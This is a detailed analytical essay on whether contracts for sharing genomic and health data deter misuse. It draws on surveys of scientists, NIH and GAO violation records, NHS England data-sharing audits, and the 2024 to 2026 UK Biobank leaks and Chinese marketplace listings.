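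The survey shows that many scientists see a required contract as an obstacle between colleagues and share materials without one. It does not measure misuse, because it did not ask whether recipients went on to use the materials badly. A biologist who mails a plasmid without a material transfer agreement breaks a university rule, but the recipient has promised nothing and so has no agreement to breach.

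A typical transfer from another academic under a material transfer agreement (MTA) took four months, and one from a company took six. About four in ten respondents reported that research projects were held up while they waited for tools. They reported 97 delays, which lasted 8.7 months on average. Nearly half disagreed that scientists could exchange tools easily under licences and MTAs, and a quarter agreed.

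Lei and colleagues report that an earlier survey of biomedical scientists by Walsh, Cho and Cohen found shorter delays. They attribute this to the survey's shorter time frame, because a survey that asks only about the last two years will miss many of the longest waits. Other work by Walsh found that transfers went more smoothly when the owner of the material asked for an MTA, perhaps because an owner who wants paperwork has already decided to share.

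Data contracts cause similar frustration. *Waiting for data* (Mello, Triantis and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers waiting for university officials to finalise and sign data use agreements, and attributes the delays to both the institutions' procedures and difficulties in negotiation. UK Biobank avoids negotiation delays by refusing to negotiate, but access still takes an average of 15 weeks from application, about as long as the four months that annoyed the biologists.

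More than 80% of the biologists doubted that academics had a special exemption from patent law, yet 77 of the 85 had not checked even once in five years whether a tool they needed was patented. In Walsh, Cho and Cohen's survey, only 5% checked regularly. One of Lei and colleagues' interviewees explained that without making money, "even if I broke the law, nothing would happen to me". In terms of the deterrence model, this scientist put the chance of punishment at about zero, probably correctly.

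The same scientist described how a contract between a university and a company comes about: "They fought it out and gave me an agreement, and I signed it." The scientist had signed but still regarded the promise as somebody else's, which illustrates the weakness of institutional signatures.

Survey answers from twenty years ago about seeds and plasmids are not enough to establish how geneticists treat health records today. Scientists cannot get controlled-access data informally from NIH or UK Biobank, and most surely see a difference between a plant gene and a patient's genome. But once a team has a lawful copy, passing it to a collaborator is even easier than mailing a plasmid, and colleagues who are used to getting research materials informally are unlikely to think worse of anyone for it.

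### What access committees can do about it

The committees that approve access requests generally say they don't know how well the agreements work afterwards. Shabani and colleagues (2016), in *Who should have access to genomic data*, interviewed 20 committee members and experts about how to choose users and hold them to account. The interviewees did not think existing sanctions and enforcement procedures were clear. Some worried that nobody could guarantee oversight of how users later handled the data, especially once it had crossed a border.

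The earlier *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) had described oversight of signed agreements as sporadic and the committees as remote from the people using the data. The 2016 paper recommended proportionate sanctions and a more active role for users' own institutions. The second recommendation relies heavily on universities, which have an interest in not discovering their own breaches.

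Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and committee members cannot easily estimate how much misuse they miss. They can speak more reliably about their own powers, however. If the people who would impose a penalty are unsure what it is, a user thinking about breaking the rules has little reason to fear it.

A newer survey suggests why committees have not done more. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 committee members from several continents. Committee work was not part of the formal job description for 71% of them. Half said requests were increasing, and hardly any had seen a decline. Six said their committee received more than 100 new requests a month, but only two said theirs reviewed that many.

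Most of this effort goes into deciding who gets access. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said their committee often or always went back to the original consent forms when judging a request. A third said checking a researcher's identity was a common cause of delay. The survey mostly covered procedure and workload, so it doesn't show whether sanctions have become clearer since the 2016 interviews. Committees may want better records, since 30 of the 35 chose record-keeping and auditability when asked what software could do for them, more than chose speed or consistency.

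The duties that agreements impose after approval do little to fill the gap. Many of the clauses listed in *Toward ethical provenance tracking* require the principal investigator to supervise the team and write periodic or final reports, so the committee learns about a project mainly from the person it is supposed to check. A dishonest investigator can report no problems, much as some Danish taxpayers underreported income that only they knew about.

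*Characterizing core outcomes of responsible stewardship for human genomic data* (2026) argues that committees should conduct periodic audits because a properly approved user can still misuse data. It notes that cloud platforms can log everything a researcher does inside them, so auditors would not have to rely on the researcher's own account. Someone would still have to read the logs, and a committee that cannot keep up with its applications is unlikely to take on that work. A provider that wants users to believe they could be audited will probably have to hire people to do the audits.

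## What violation records and audits show

Committees that rely on researchers' own reports still discover some breaches. NIH has published a short description of every violation it recorded in dbGaP's first eleven years, and these descriptions show fairly concretely how scientists break data use agreements. England's health service audits organisations that hold its patient data and publishes the results.

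### NIH's 38 cases

By 1 July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. That is 0.09% of requests, which NIH rounds to 0.1%. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes each case, usually in enough detail to tell who was at fault.

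| NIH's category | Cases | Caused by users or their institutions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data submission | 7 | 0 | A scientist deposits data from people who had not consented to broad sharing |
| Research use or data access | 24 | 13 | A user runs a study that the approved request did not mention |
| Data security | 2 | 1 | A software bug records a refusal as an approval |
| Publication embargo | 5 | 4 | A user publishes before the depositors' head start has ended |
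| Total | 38 | 18 | |

Users and their institutions caused fewer than half of the violations. NIH staff or software caused 12. For example, committees approved requests by mistake, and NIH twice swapped the labels on a pair of datasets, which made data restricted to non-profit research appear open to any researcher. Scientists who deposited data caused the other eight.

No promise by users could have prevented those 20 cases. In one, a depositor included the data of a participant who had withdrawn, and 49 approved users downloaded the file. In another, 64 users downloaded a dataset that included data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing. NIH asked these users to destroy their copies and reports that it confirmed they had, but does not explain how it confirmed this.

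Seven of the 18 breaches by users were research that the approved request did not cover. Two of those seven also broke limits the depositing institution had set on the data. Four users or trainees published or presented their work too early, or tried to. Three users gave outsiders access to data. One put records on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them, one posted participants' details on a public website, and one sent data to a journal that wanted them for peer review. The remaining four cases were an unencrypted email, an upload to a cloud service that NIH did not yet allow, a download by a user who had changed university without applying again, and a security weakness that an institution fixed before anyone exploited it.

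None of the 38 cases involved selling records or trying to identify a participant. Either nobody did these things in eleven years or nobody reported them to NIH. Most of the users' breaches seem to have come from impatience or ignorance of the rules, and at least one user who went beyond their approved project reported it themselves.

NIH suspended the users responsible in 14 of the 18 cases, for between one and six months, after which they could apply again. Research outside the approved project usually led to a three-month suspension, or six months if it also broke the limits on the dataset. Breaking a publication embargo led to a six-month suspension, twice the usual length for unapproved research, even though NIH states that embargo violations "have no impact on research participant protections". Embargo violations are also much easier to discover, since anyone can compare a paper's date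 with the end of the embargo.

NIH did not clearly give lighter penalties to users who reported their own violations. One user who reported going beyond the approved project was suspended for three months, the same as users whose cases mention no such report. Another told NIH within 24 hours of learning that their records had reached three outsiders, and was suspended for six months. Suspensions like these discourage reporting.

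### GAO's 40 cases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted violations from the point where NIH's list ended. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) lists 40 violations that NIH confirmed in the nearly six years to May 2024, and 36 of them concerned restricted data.

The largest group was ten cases in which papers failed to cite the NIH database. GAO does not regard this as mishandling data but included it for completeness. Seven cases involved research outside the approved request, and seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers. There were three cases each of research that broke limits on reuse, access by unapproved people, and failure to de-identify data. The other seven varied, and included NIH systems giving the wrong people access.

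NIH imposed penalties in only eight cases, and GAO counts even a remediation plan as a penalty. In such a plan, the researcher agrees how to correct the violation and prevent another. Nine cases were still under investigation in September 2024. NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported their own violation and quickly corrected it. This is more lenient than how some users were treated before 2018, and it probably gives honest researchers a better reason to report violations.

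NIH learned of the violations from researchers who reported themselves, from whistleblowers, and from data access committees that noticed problems in the reports users file when they renew or close a project. The committees check whether the research stayed within its approved scope, whether papers cite the database, and whether the team included anyone without approval. They can't use these reports to find a forgotten copy on an unencrypted laptop or an analysis that the researcher left out.

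GAO found that NIH does not proactively check whether users encrypt the data or restrict physical access to their servers. NIH examines an institution's security only when it has reason to suspect an incident, although All of Us, a programme it supports, carries out random checks on its own platform. GAO concluded that NIH may be missing violations that researchers do not report, and recommended that it monitor compliance proactively and comprehensively.

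NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive reviews would be challenging because of the volume of genomic research they oversee. Users made about 47,200 requests for restricted data in the 2023 financial year alone. GAO replied that NIH already reviews renewal requests and progress reports and could make better use of them, and NIH accepted the recommendation. Researchers write these reports themselves, so by reading them more closely NIH would probably find more missing citations but little that anyone is trying to hide.

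The same GAO report covers the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which holds four smaller collections of genomic data and had identified no security incidents related to genomic research by September 2024. However, two of the collections had received or approved only 23 requests between them since the 2018 financial year. Even if one in twenty approved projects had an incident and CDC discovered every one, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in 23 projects. CDC's centres also differ in how closely they monitor users. One study's staff visit users' sites at least every two years, while the centre responsible for birth defects data relies on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own breaches.

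### Why the totals differ

*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), in the New York Times, reports that data from NIH's genomic repositories have been improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left vulnerable to theft at least 63 times since 2007. This count is smaller than the 78 cases reached by adding NIH's 38 and GAO's 40.

The newspaper does not show how it reached 63, but the five embargo violations on NIH's list and the ten missing citations on GAO's would explain the difference of 15, because neither fits the newspaper's definition. Excluding them leaves 33 cases from the first period and 30 from the second.

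The 63 incidents still include NIH's own mistakes, such as committees approving the wrong request, so not all of them are misuse by scientists. The list may also omit some misuse. NIH told GAO that none of the incidents up to May 2024 involved China or the other countries that the US government treats as security risks. However, McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained data from a study of American children by faking a link to an American university. NIH may have discovered this after GAO's period ended, or kept it off the list.

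Between the two periods, the count rose from about 3.5 violations a year to nearly 7. Excluding embargo violations and missing citations, it rose from 3 a year to 5. This is poor evidence that scientists were behaving worse, because NIH's list covers only dbGaP while GAO asked about all 28 of NIH's genomic repositories, and the number of users had grown.

The number of requests is also hard to interpret. NIH told the New York Times that it had approved more than 92,000 since 2007, which would make the 63 cases about 0.07% of the total. But GAO reported 47,200 requests in one year, with about 78% approved, or nearly 37,000 approvals in that year alone. The two figures must count different things, perhaps because only one includes yearly renewals.

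### From recorded breaches to actual ones

A provider's records contain only the breaches that it discovers, so

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

NIH's recorded breach rate of 0.09% is the true rate only if NIH discovered every breach. If it discovered one in ten, the true rate was 0.9%, and if it discovered one in a hundred, it was 9%. Nothing NIH has published shows which of these is closest, because no one can calculate a detection rate from the detected cases alone.

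Providers also want to know how many of their users break their promises, and one geneticist may file several requests for different datasets. By 2014 NIH had approved nearly 21,000 requests from about 3,300 investigators, or roughly six each. If that ratio still held in 2018, the 42,292 requests came from about 6,600 investigators. Counting only the 18 breaches by users, the recorded rate is then 0.27% of investigators, or about one in 370.

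| Share of breaches that NIH discovers | True rate, as a share of requests (all 38 cases) | True rate, as a share of investigators (the 18 user cases) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| One in ten | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| One in a hundred | 9% | 27% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for most kinds of breach, since colleagues, journals and depositing scientists all see published work. The table also assumes that NIH discovers every kind equally well, which is almost certainly wrong. Suppose it discovers half of all embargo violations but only one in twenty studies outside the approved project. The four recorded embargo violations by users would then represent 8 real ones, and the seven unapproved studies would represent 140. Embargo violations would appear more than half as common as unapproved studies in NIH's records, when they were really about a seventeenth as common.

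The detection rate for unpublished studies must be even lower. A collaborator of Bryan Pesta, the professor who obtained the children's data behind the New York Times story, wrote in an email that unpublished analyses would still be useful to their group.

A provider could estimate the true breach rate without reviewing every project. Suppose NIH chose 100 projects at random and investigated them thoroughly. If 0.9% of projects had a breach, the investigators would expect to find about one, and if 9% did, about nine. They could accept the 9% figure if they found four or more breaches and the 0.9% figure otherwise. This rule would be wrong about 2% of the time if the true rate were 9%, and about 1% of the time if it were 0.9%. If the investigators could find only half the breaches, they would need to examine about 200 projects.

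NIH's objection about volume therefore applies to reviewing every project but not to estimating how common breaches are, because the sample size needed depends on how rare breaches are and hardly at all on the number of projects. Volume matters much more for deterrence. With 100 audits a year spread over 6,600 investigators, each would have about a 1.5% chance of being audited, well below the 5% chance of punishment needed to deter the postdoctoral researcher offered £5,000 in the earlier example. NIH could raise that chance where it matters most by concentrating audits on projects with warning signs, but it would still need a separate random sample to estimate the overall breach rate.

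### How an English audit works

NHS England, which runs the English health service, already carries out audits of this kind. It supplies patient data to universities, companies, charities and other public bodies. Each recipient signs a framework contract, which sets general terms, and a data sharing agreement, which specifies the datasets, the purpose, the storage locations and the outside firms that may handle the data. Together, the two documents serve as a data use agreement.

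NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits* explains that auditors check whether a recipient's practices match these documents and the recipient's own policies. In May 2026, for example, they spent four days examining how a department at the University of Oxford handles a collection of bowel cancer records, interviewing its staff by video. NHS England began using a guide for remote audits in November 2020, during the pandemic, and carried out all the recent audits described below remotely. NHS England cautions in its reports that the auditors could not see some controls they would normally check on site, such as the building's physical security.

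The auditors sort their findings into grades. An "agreement nonconformity" is a failure to meet a term of the contract, such as keeping data at a secure site other than the one named. An "organisation nonconformity" is a failure to follow the recipient's own rules. An "observation" is a situation that could become a failure if nobody acts, for example if future users of the data haven't yet been trained. Auditors can also suggest improvements, which the recipient may ignore, and mark documents they need to see later.

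The overall risk rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical depends on the findings and the sensitivity of the data. The recipient confirms that the report is accurate, NHS England publishes it, and the recipient writes a plan to correct the problems. Auditors later review the evidence that the recipient has corrected them, often from their desks, or pass the review to a colleague in another team. After an audit of Manchester's main hospital trust, NHS England closed every finding based on documents the trust supplied in January and February 2026. After an audit of Our Future Health, it left one observation open for further monitoring.

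NHS England can suspend a recipient's access, but it weighs any penalty against the harm to patient care. After a significant breach it may require the recipient to destroy the data, and it may report breaches involving personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Failing to follow the agreement does not by itself mean that anyone broke data protection law or put patients' privacy at risk.

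### Breaches without penalties

The BMJ published an investigation of these audits in May 2022, when NHS Digital (now part of NHS England) carried them out. The reporter, Esther Oxford, found that hundreds of organisations had breached their agreements over seven years, including drug companies, universities and the local NHS bodies that buy care for patients. None had lost access to data as a result, according to the journal's summary, *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (Medical Xpress, 2022).

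Auditors rated some breaches as high risk, including those by GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London. In another high-risk case, local NHS bodies let the company Virgin Care receive identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. Virgin Care then kept the auditors out for several weeks and refused to delete the data.

NHS Digital argued that it worked with organisations to correct problems, and that cutting off data could do more harm than the breach. Local NHS bodies would be unable to buy care without their data, and a clinical trial that lost its data could not deliver its benefits. This argument is reasonable in any single case, but it makes the threat of termination much weaker than the contract suggests, because a recipient that knows patients depend on its work can expect to keep its access. The threat is more credible for dbGaP, where suspending a geneticist mostly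 affects that geneticist.

The threat of being reported to the regulator could also have deterred recipients from breaching their agreements. But the regulator could not tell the BMJ whether NHS Digital had ever reported a company or university for a breach, and its website listed no enforcement action against any of them.

The campaign group medConfidential had made a similar complaint, that no recipient had received a lasting sanction and that NHS Digital had published no record of follow-up in some cases. One example it gave was Harvey Walsh, a company that had boasted of holding over a billion linked patient records. An audit found the company in breach of its contract in September 2016, and the next audit report, published in April 2017, revealed what medConfidential took to be at least four breaches of data protection law. The first audit brought no penalty and does not seem to have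 made the company more careful.

It is unclear how many of the BMJ's "hundreds" of breaches were serious. Almost any thorough audit will find something, and an out-of-date register of data assets counts as a breach, as does giving patients' names to a company. More recent reports show typical findings.

### Twelve audits from 2025 and 2026

The table covers twelve audits whose reports NHS England published between March 2025 and August 2026. NHS England's *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists others, including an audit of Hull's hospital trust.

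| Recipient | Date of audit | Risk rating | Agreement nonconformities | A notable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Future Health | December 2024 | Low | 3 | No regular review of some accounts with special privileges |
| UK Biobank | March 2025 | Low | 2 | Too little evidence of how researchers had destroyed data |
| Home Office | June 2025 | Low | 1 | Missing certificate for data destroyed a year earlier |
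| Intensive Care National Audit and Research Centre | August 2025 | Low | 0 | A doctoral student's training record was missing |
| NHS South-East London | September 2025 | Medium | 3 | No contract to show for a firm processing the data |
| University of York, health economics centre | October 2025 | Low | 2 | Last security check was in 2022 |
| University of Bristol | January 2026 | Low | 1 | Changed its rules for users without telling NHS England |
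| Cambridge's hospital trust and university | January 2026 | Low | 1 | No proof of the terms between a contractor and its cloud host |
| University of Oxford, population health department | May 2026 | Medium | 5 | Data processed outside the UK without notice |
| Beamtree UK, an analytics company | May 2026 | Low | 3 | Hospitals could download records, which the agreement did not cover |
| University of Leeds | June 2026 | Low | 1 | Breach procedure did not mention telling NHS England |
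| GRAIL, a cancer-testing company, and Queen Mary University of London | June 2026 | Low | 0 | Details of one processor about to go out of date |

Ten of the twelve recipients had broken at least one term, with 22 agreement nonconformities between them. That rate is roughly a thousand times NIH's 0.09%, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by English recipients being less trustworthy than American ones. Much of the difference must arise because English auditors actively look for violations. Another part comes from the unit, since an audit covers all of an organisation's duties under an agreement, while NIH's figure is a share of requests.

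Most of the 22 findings concern records, policies and contracts. Only a couple concern where the data went or who could download them, and neither of those is misuse in the ordinary sense. NHS England found that someone had processed the Oxford department's data outside the UK, but the department had dealt with this before the audit ended. Beamtree had a download function that hospitals could use only for their own patients' records. NHS England knew about it from the company's application but had left it out of the agreement.

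These twelve are probably not a random sample, and even if they were, two in twelve would be consistent with anything from about 5% to 45% of all recipients having a breach of this more substantial kind. NHS England labels some audits "routine" and others "focused", and does not explain how it chooses whom to audit. It may favour large and sensitive collections, which have more rules to follow but also more staff to help follow them.

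The grades are not entirely consistent either. Five of the twelve recipients had incident procedures that did not properly cover telling NHS England about a breach. NHS England graded this as an agreement nonconformity at UK Biobank and Leeds, but it recorded almost the same omission as an observation at Our Future Health and only suggested an improvement at South-East London. Differences in the number of nonconformities between organisations, or over time, therefore partly reflect auditors' grading habits.

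That gap in the procedures is probably the most important finding in the twelve reports, because an institution can report a breach promptly only if the person who notices it knows whom to tell. Five of the twelve recipients had not written down whom to tell, even though NHS England audits them. Nobody routinely audits universities that hold NIH data, so they seem unlikely to do much better.

Like NIH's oversight, the audits provide little evidence of how recipients actually used the data. All twelve reports state that the recipient "confirmed" it was using the data only for the agreed purposes. To test that, an auditor would need to see what analysts had run, which may not be possible. At York, NHS England noted that the university kept access logs but had not switched on the feature that records activity on individual files.

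The audits do get small failures corrected quickly. The Home Office produced its missing destruction certificate afterwards, and Beamtree corrected an invalid registration with the regulator straight after its interviews. These recipients probably did not intend to break their agreements. They had lost track of what the agreements required, and the audits reminded them, which is useful even if it deters nobody.

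Neither system is therefore a good test of deterrence. NIH suspended most of the users it caught before 2018 but hardly looked for breaches, so the chance of punishment was small. England's auditors do look for breaches, but recipients found in breach have faced little punishment.

NHS England's March 2025 audit of UK Biobank went further than the other audits because UK Biobank passes NHS records on to other institutions under its MTA. NHS England chose 25 of those institutions at random, making sure that the sample included some abroad, some that had downloaded data and some whose projects had closed. It then examined the documents UK Biobank held on each, including the signed agreement, application, approval record, latest annual report and any confirmation that the institution had destroyed its data.

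The paperwork was mostly in order. Six of the 25 had not completed their latest annual report, but UK Biobank explained each case and the auditors accepted the explanations. The auditors' main criticism was that UK Biobank did not ask institutions to say how they had destroyed the data, or to list where the copies had been. They rated the risk as Low.

All the evidence about the 25 institutions came from UK Biobank's own files. These files could show that an institution had promised to destroy its copy and later said it had, but not that it did destroy it.

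## UK Biobank, 2012 to 2026

Thirteen months after NHS England's auditors rated the risk at UK Biobank as Low, an anonymous emailer told UK Biobank that its volunteers' records were on sale on a Chinese website. By then tens of thousands of researchers had worked with the data under a material transfer agreement (MTA), which probably makes UK Biobank the largest test of access by contract that outsiders can follow in any detail. It was not a controlled test, because nobody received the data without a contract and UK Biobank tightened its rules partway through.

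### How the copies spread

When UK Biobank opened its collection in 2012, it sent each project only the data needed to answer a question the researchers had stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data on the volunteers became available, it began releasing broad datasets for exploratory work. Applications from abroad rose substantially, especially from the United States. In 2019, senior figures from two of its funders attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use the data. The files had grown and many users were further away, but UK Biobank still relied on vetting applicants, signing MTAs and checking publications.

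In June 2026, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reported that more than 4,000 projects had received downloads by mid-2024. The hosted platform had been open to all approved researchers since September 2021, but until 2024 only the whole genome sequences had to stay there. Researchers could copy almost everything else to their own computers.

In August 2024 UK Biobank finished marking the data files it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing workspaces. Researchers still needed to export their results, so the platform let them download files they had created. Although the rules forbade it, a user could still open a table of participants' records, alter it, save it as a new file and export it as a result. The company that runs the platform watched for unusual downloads, but it could raise an alarm only after a file had been downloaded. UK Biobank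 judged that checking every file by hand would take too many staff, and was planning an automated output check for 2027.

About 3,000 projects were still running in mid-2024, and they kept the copies they had already downloaded. Their agreements allowed this until their three-year terms ended, and the last term ends in April 2027. Some imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created exemptions, which about 200 institutions now hold.

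### Records on GitHub

UK Biobank first found participants' records on a public code repository in 2022, according to a message to volunteers from its chief executive, Collins (2026). The researcher who had posted them took them down, and UK Biobank reminded every approved user of the ban on sharing. It then found more cases as journals pressed more authors to publish their code.

On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had exposed UK Biobank records online dozens of times. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 volunteers, according to Digital Health News' *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. Anybody could have copied such a file before UK Biobank noticed it.

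UK Biobank has sent GitHub takedown notices under US copyright law to get files removed. GitHub never signed the MTA, so UK Biobank has no contract to enforce against it. UK Biobank sent 80 notices between July and December 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford who tracks the notices, had found 110 by 23 April 2026. In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, posted under the name Cynddl, Rocher counted 197 targeted repositories belonging to 170 developers around the world.

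If all 170 developers were approved users, they would be about 0.8% of the roughly 22,000 researchers who had used the data. The true share could be lower, because some of the developers may have copied a file from somebody else and never had an agreement with UK Biobank. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out uploads that researchers removed when UK Biobank asked them directly, as in 2022.

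The rush of notices in late 2025 also doesn't mean that researchers had become more careless. By March 2026 UK Biobank had software searching code repositories every day, and some of the files it found may have been online for years. UK Biobank had also made training in data security mandatory and built a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it. Judging whether either measure helped would require knowing when people uploaded the files, but Rocher's figures only count notices.

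The uploads fit the prediction that threats have little effect on carelessness. The researchers' institutions had all promised not to share the data, and a ban would have hurt them, yet files kept appearing because the people uploading them didn't realize they were sharing the data. The Oversight Committee relied on the simpler remedy of keeping the data on the platform, so that researchers would have no records on their laptops to upload by mistake.

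UK Biobank and its critics disagree about how much harm these uploads could do. A Guardian reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the leaked data using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation. Collins does not regard this as a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had willingly supplied those facts. Rocher and Morley, in a BMJ editorial titled *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, object that two easily known facts were enough to find the diagnoses. Their argument is stronger, since many people have relatives and colleagues who know both.

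UK Biobank also says it knows of no case in which someone identified a volunteer without the volunteer's help. This is mildly reassuring at best, because someone who looked up a neighbour in a downloaded file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

### The "race science" claim

The Guardian had reported a different sort of leak in October 2024. Undercover footage showed members of a group that promotes "race science", a pseudoscience about inborn differences between races, claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. If the claim was true, this would have been deliberate misuse of a kind that many volunteers would find far more offensive than a careless upload.

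In *A message to our participants* (17 October 2024), UK Biobank denied that the group had its data. It said that it had never approved any of the people the newspaper named, and that it had blocked the group's leading figure, Kirkegaard, and his team at the Human Diversity Foundation from access because they were not genuine researchers. A specialist firm had searched the internet and the dark web and found nothing of concern. In the part of the transcript that UK Biobank had seen, the speakers mentioned a file type it doesn't use. It also said that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have the data while he was still trying to get them.

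*UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (Digital Health News, 2024) reports that Collins concluded the group was probably using summary statistics, which anyone can download. The detail about the file type is decent evidence for this, but the other reasons are weaker. People without approval can get the data from someone who has approval, so the group's lack of approval doesn't rule out that it had the data. An internet search would also miss a file passed privately between people.

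The newspaper refused to hand over its full recording, which UK Biobank said was impeding its investigation. The evidence that both sides made public does not prove the claim. Collins expressed confidence at the time that the access procedures were working, but events in 2026 gave reason to doubt how much UK Biobank's searches could find. It was paying a firm to monitor the internet and the dark web then, too, but nobody at the firm or at UK Biobank noticed records on sale on one of China's main consumer marketplaces.

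### The listings on Xianyu

An anonymous email arrived on 14 April 2026. The sender, presumably a researcher in China, reported that someone was selling participants' records on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned website where people sell things to each other. UK Biobank's staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers that seemed relevant. Nearly all offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were available for free. Three appeared to offer individual records.

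UK Biobank could trace these records because it gives each project its own set of participant codes. Its analysts posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots from one seller, and matched the codes in them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. They traced the other two listings in much the same way. However, the codes identify a project, not a person, and several institutions may share a project.

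By Friday 17 April UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions, reported itself to the data protection regulator and asked Alibaba to take the listings down. The following Monday it asked the British government for help. With support from the Chinese government, Alibaba removed the listings and began searching automatically for new ones. On 25 April a second anonymous informant pointed to MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis.

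The table gives the state of the four investigations when the committee reported in June.

| Project that the codes pointed to | What was on offer | Explanation given to UK Biobank | UK Biobank's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records said to cover all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnoses | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and listed them | Ban on the hospital |
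| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of records | No explanation for the screenshot; the seller's dataset came from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Ban on both hospitals, which UK Biobank may reconsider |
| Tongji Hospital | Records including some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account, exported the data and listed them | Ban on the hospital |
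| Soochow University | A screenshot of records in MUMDATA's training materials | None by June | Demand to delete the data and explain the link with MUMDATA |

The committee found that the data listed for sale were tables, and UK Biobank has never let anyone download whole genome sequences. In the two cases with a full explanation, the sellers were individuals who should not have been on the platform. Early press accounts got parts of this wrong. The Next Web, for example, described three institutions listing volunteers' genomes for sale.

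The tables were sensitive even without the genomes. Minister Ian Murray told Parliament that they could include month and year of birth, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). One seller also offered diagnosis codes. A buyer with both could try what the Guardian's reporter had done a month earlier.

### What the committee could not check

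All five members of the Oversight Committee already sat on other UK Biobank committees, and its chair also chaired the one responsible for audit and risk. UK Biobank's general counsel was the committee's secretary. The committee did hire an independent risk expert, whom it did not name, and it was frank in its report about several of UK Biobank's failures. It apologised for moving too slowly to police what researchers did with the data.

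UK Biobank also acknowledged that it could verify little. Most of what it knew about the sellers came from the institutions and their lead researchers, and it didn't know why the sellers had acted or who stood to gain. It had started to read the platform's archived logs, which went back to mid-2024, but expected this to take time and warned that the logs might be incomplete.

The lead researchers had an interest in who was blamed, because a hospital looks less complicit if the culprit is a temporary employee with a borrowed login than if it is the hospital's own registered researcher. Both explanations may well be true, and the postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital is said to have confessed. But UK Biobank had not confirmed either from the logs when the committee reported.

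The Beijing case is the least clear. The committee wrote in its summary that UK Biobank believed the individuals in all three cases had altered records on the platform and exported them. In its detailed account, however, the committee did not explain how a screenshot with codes from the Beijing project ended up in the listing. The project's lead researcher had obtained the seller's dataset, which UK Biobank traced to the Shanghai project, a collaboration between four institutions. In June UK Biobank was still waiting to learn what had happened in Shanghai, but it had already banned the two hospitals in the Beijing project, although the dataset had not come from that project.

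The evidence that nobody bought the data is also weak. Xianyu does not deliver data, so sellers have to send files by other means, and some mentioned a cloud storage service. Alibaba could probably see what buyers paid through its site, but not every file that sellers sent. A firm working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real participants' records from the Tongji seller, and the lead researcher in Beijing obtained a whole dataset from another. If these investigators could get data, a real customer could have done so earlier. "No confirmed sales" would be a safer description, and the committee uses similar words elsewhere in its report.

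The independent expert thought that without the tip UK Biobank might never have known. UK Biobank's own monitoring had not picked up any of the 160 or so listings that mentioned it. The expert also pointed out that it is difficult to build monitoring that reliably finds this kind of exposure. The number of sales UK Biobank knows of is therefore weak evidence of how many there have been.

All the institutions in the table are Chinese, partly because of where people looked. Both informants were presumably in China, and UK Biobank then searched a Chinese marketplace. Rocher and Morley mention that one in five successful applications came from China, so we would expect some Chinese cases even if researchers there behave like everyone else. Nobody reported an equally thorough search of marketplaces in other countries.

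### Old copies

Far more institutions had failed to meet a written obligation to UK Biobank. It had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before August 2024. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted the data.

The committee did not explain how these two groups overlap. If all 700 are among the 1,500, then 47% of the institutions allowed to download data are overdue. If the 1,500 are only the institutions with agreements still in force, the 700 are additional, and an unknown number of others have finished and confirmed. The failure rate could then be much lower, so "nearly half" is not an established figure.

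These institutions may not have misused anything. A department may have wiped its server years ago and ignored the form, or the lead researcher may have left and never read the emails. Others among the 700 presumably still have everything they downloaded. UK Biobank can only find out which institutions still have data by asking each of them, and it would have to trust their answers.

Confirming deletion is unusual among the duties in the MTA because UK Biobank can see at once when somebody fails to do it. It must have detected close to 100% of missing confirmations, yet hundreds of institutions failed to comply. UK Biobank sent reminders and had the power to suspend access, but a team that has finished its project has no access to lose. This is the clearest evidence in the case that being caught does not deter people when no penalty follows.

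UK Biobank could have threatened every project at any university that stayed silent, but it does not seem to have done so until it closed the platform and had to decide whom to let back in.

The committee recommended auditing institutions selected by risk to check that they had deleted the data, and considered that the MTA already allowed this. An audit requires suspicion of a serious incident, which years of silence from an institution might justify. An institution that returned the form promptly but kept a copy of the data would give UK Biobank no obvious grounds to audit it.

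Old copies also create a risk that nobody had to consider in 2012. The committee warned that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A team that trained a model on its download and then deleted every file as promised might still have some of the data in the model, and could unknowingly release it by sharing the model.

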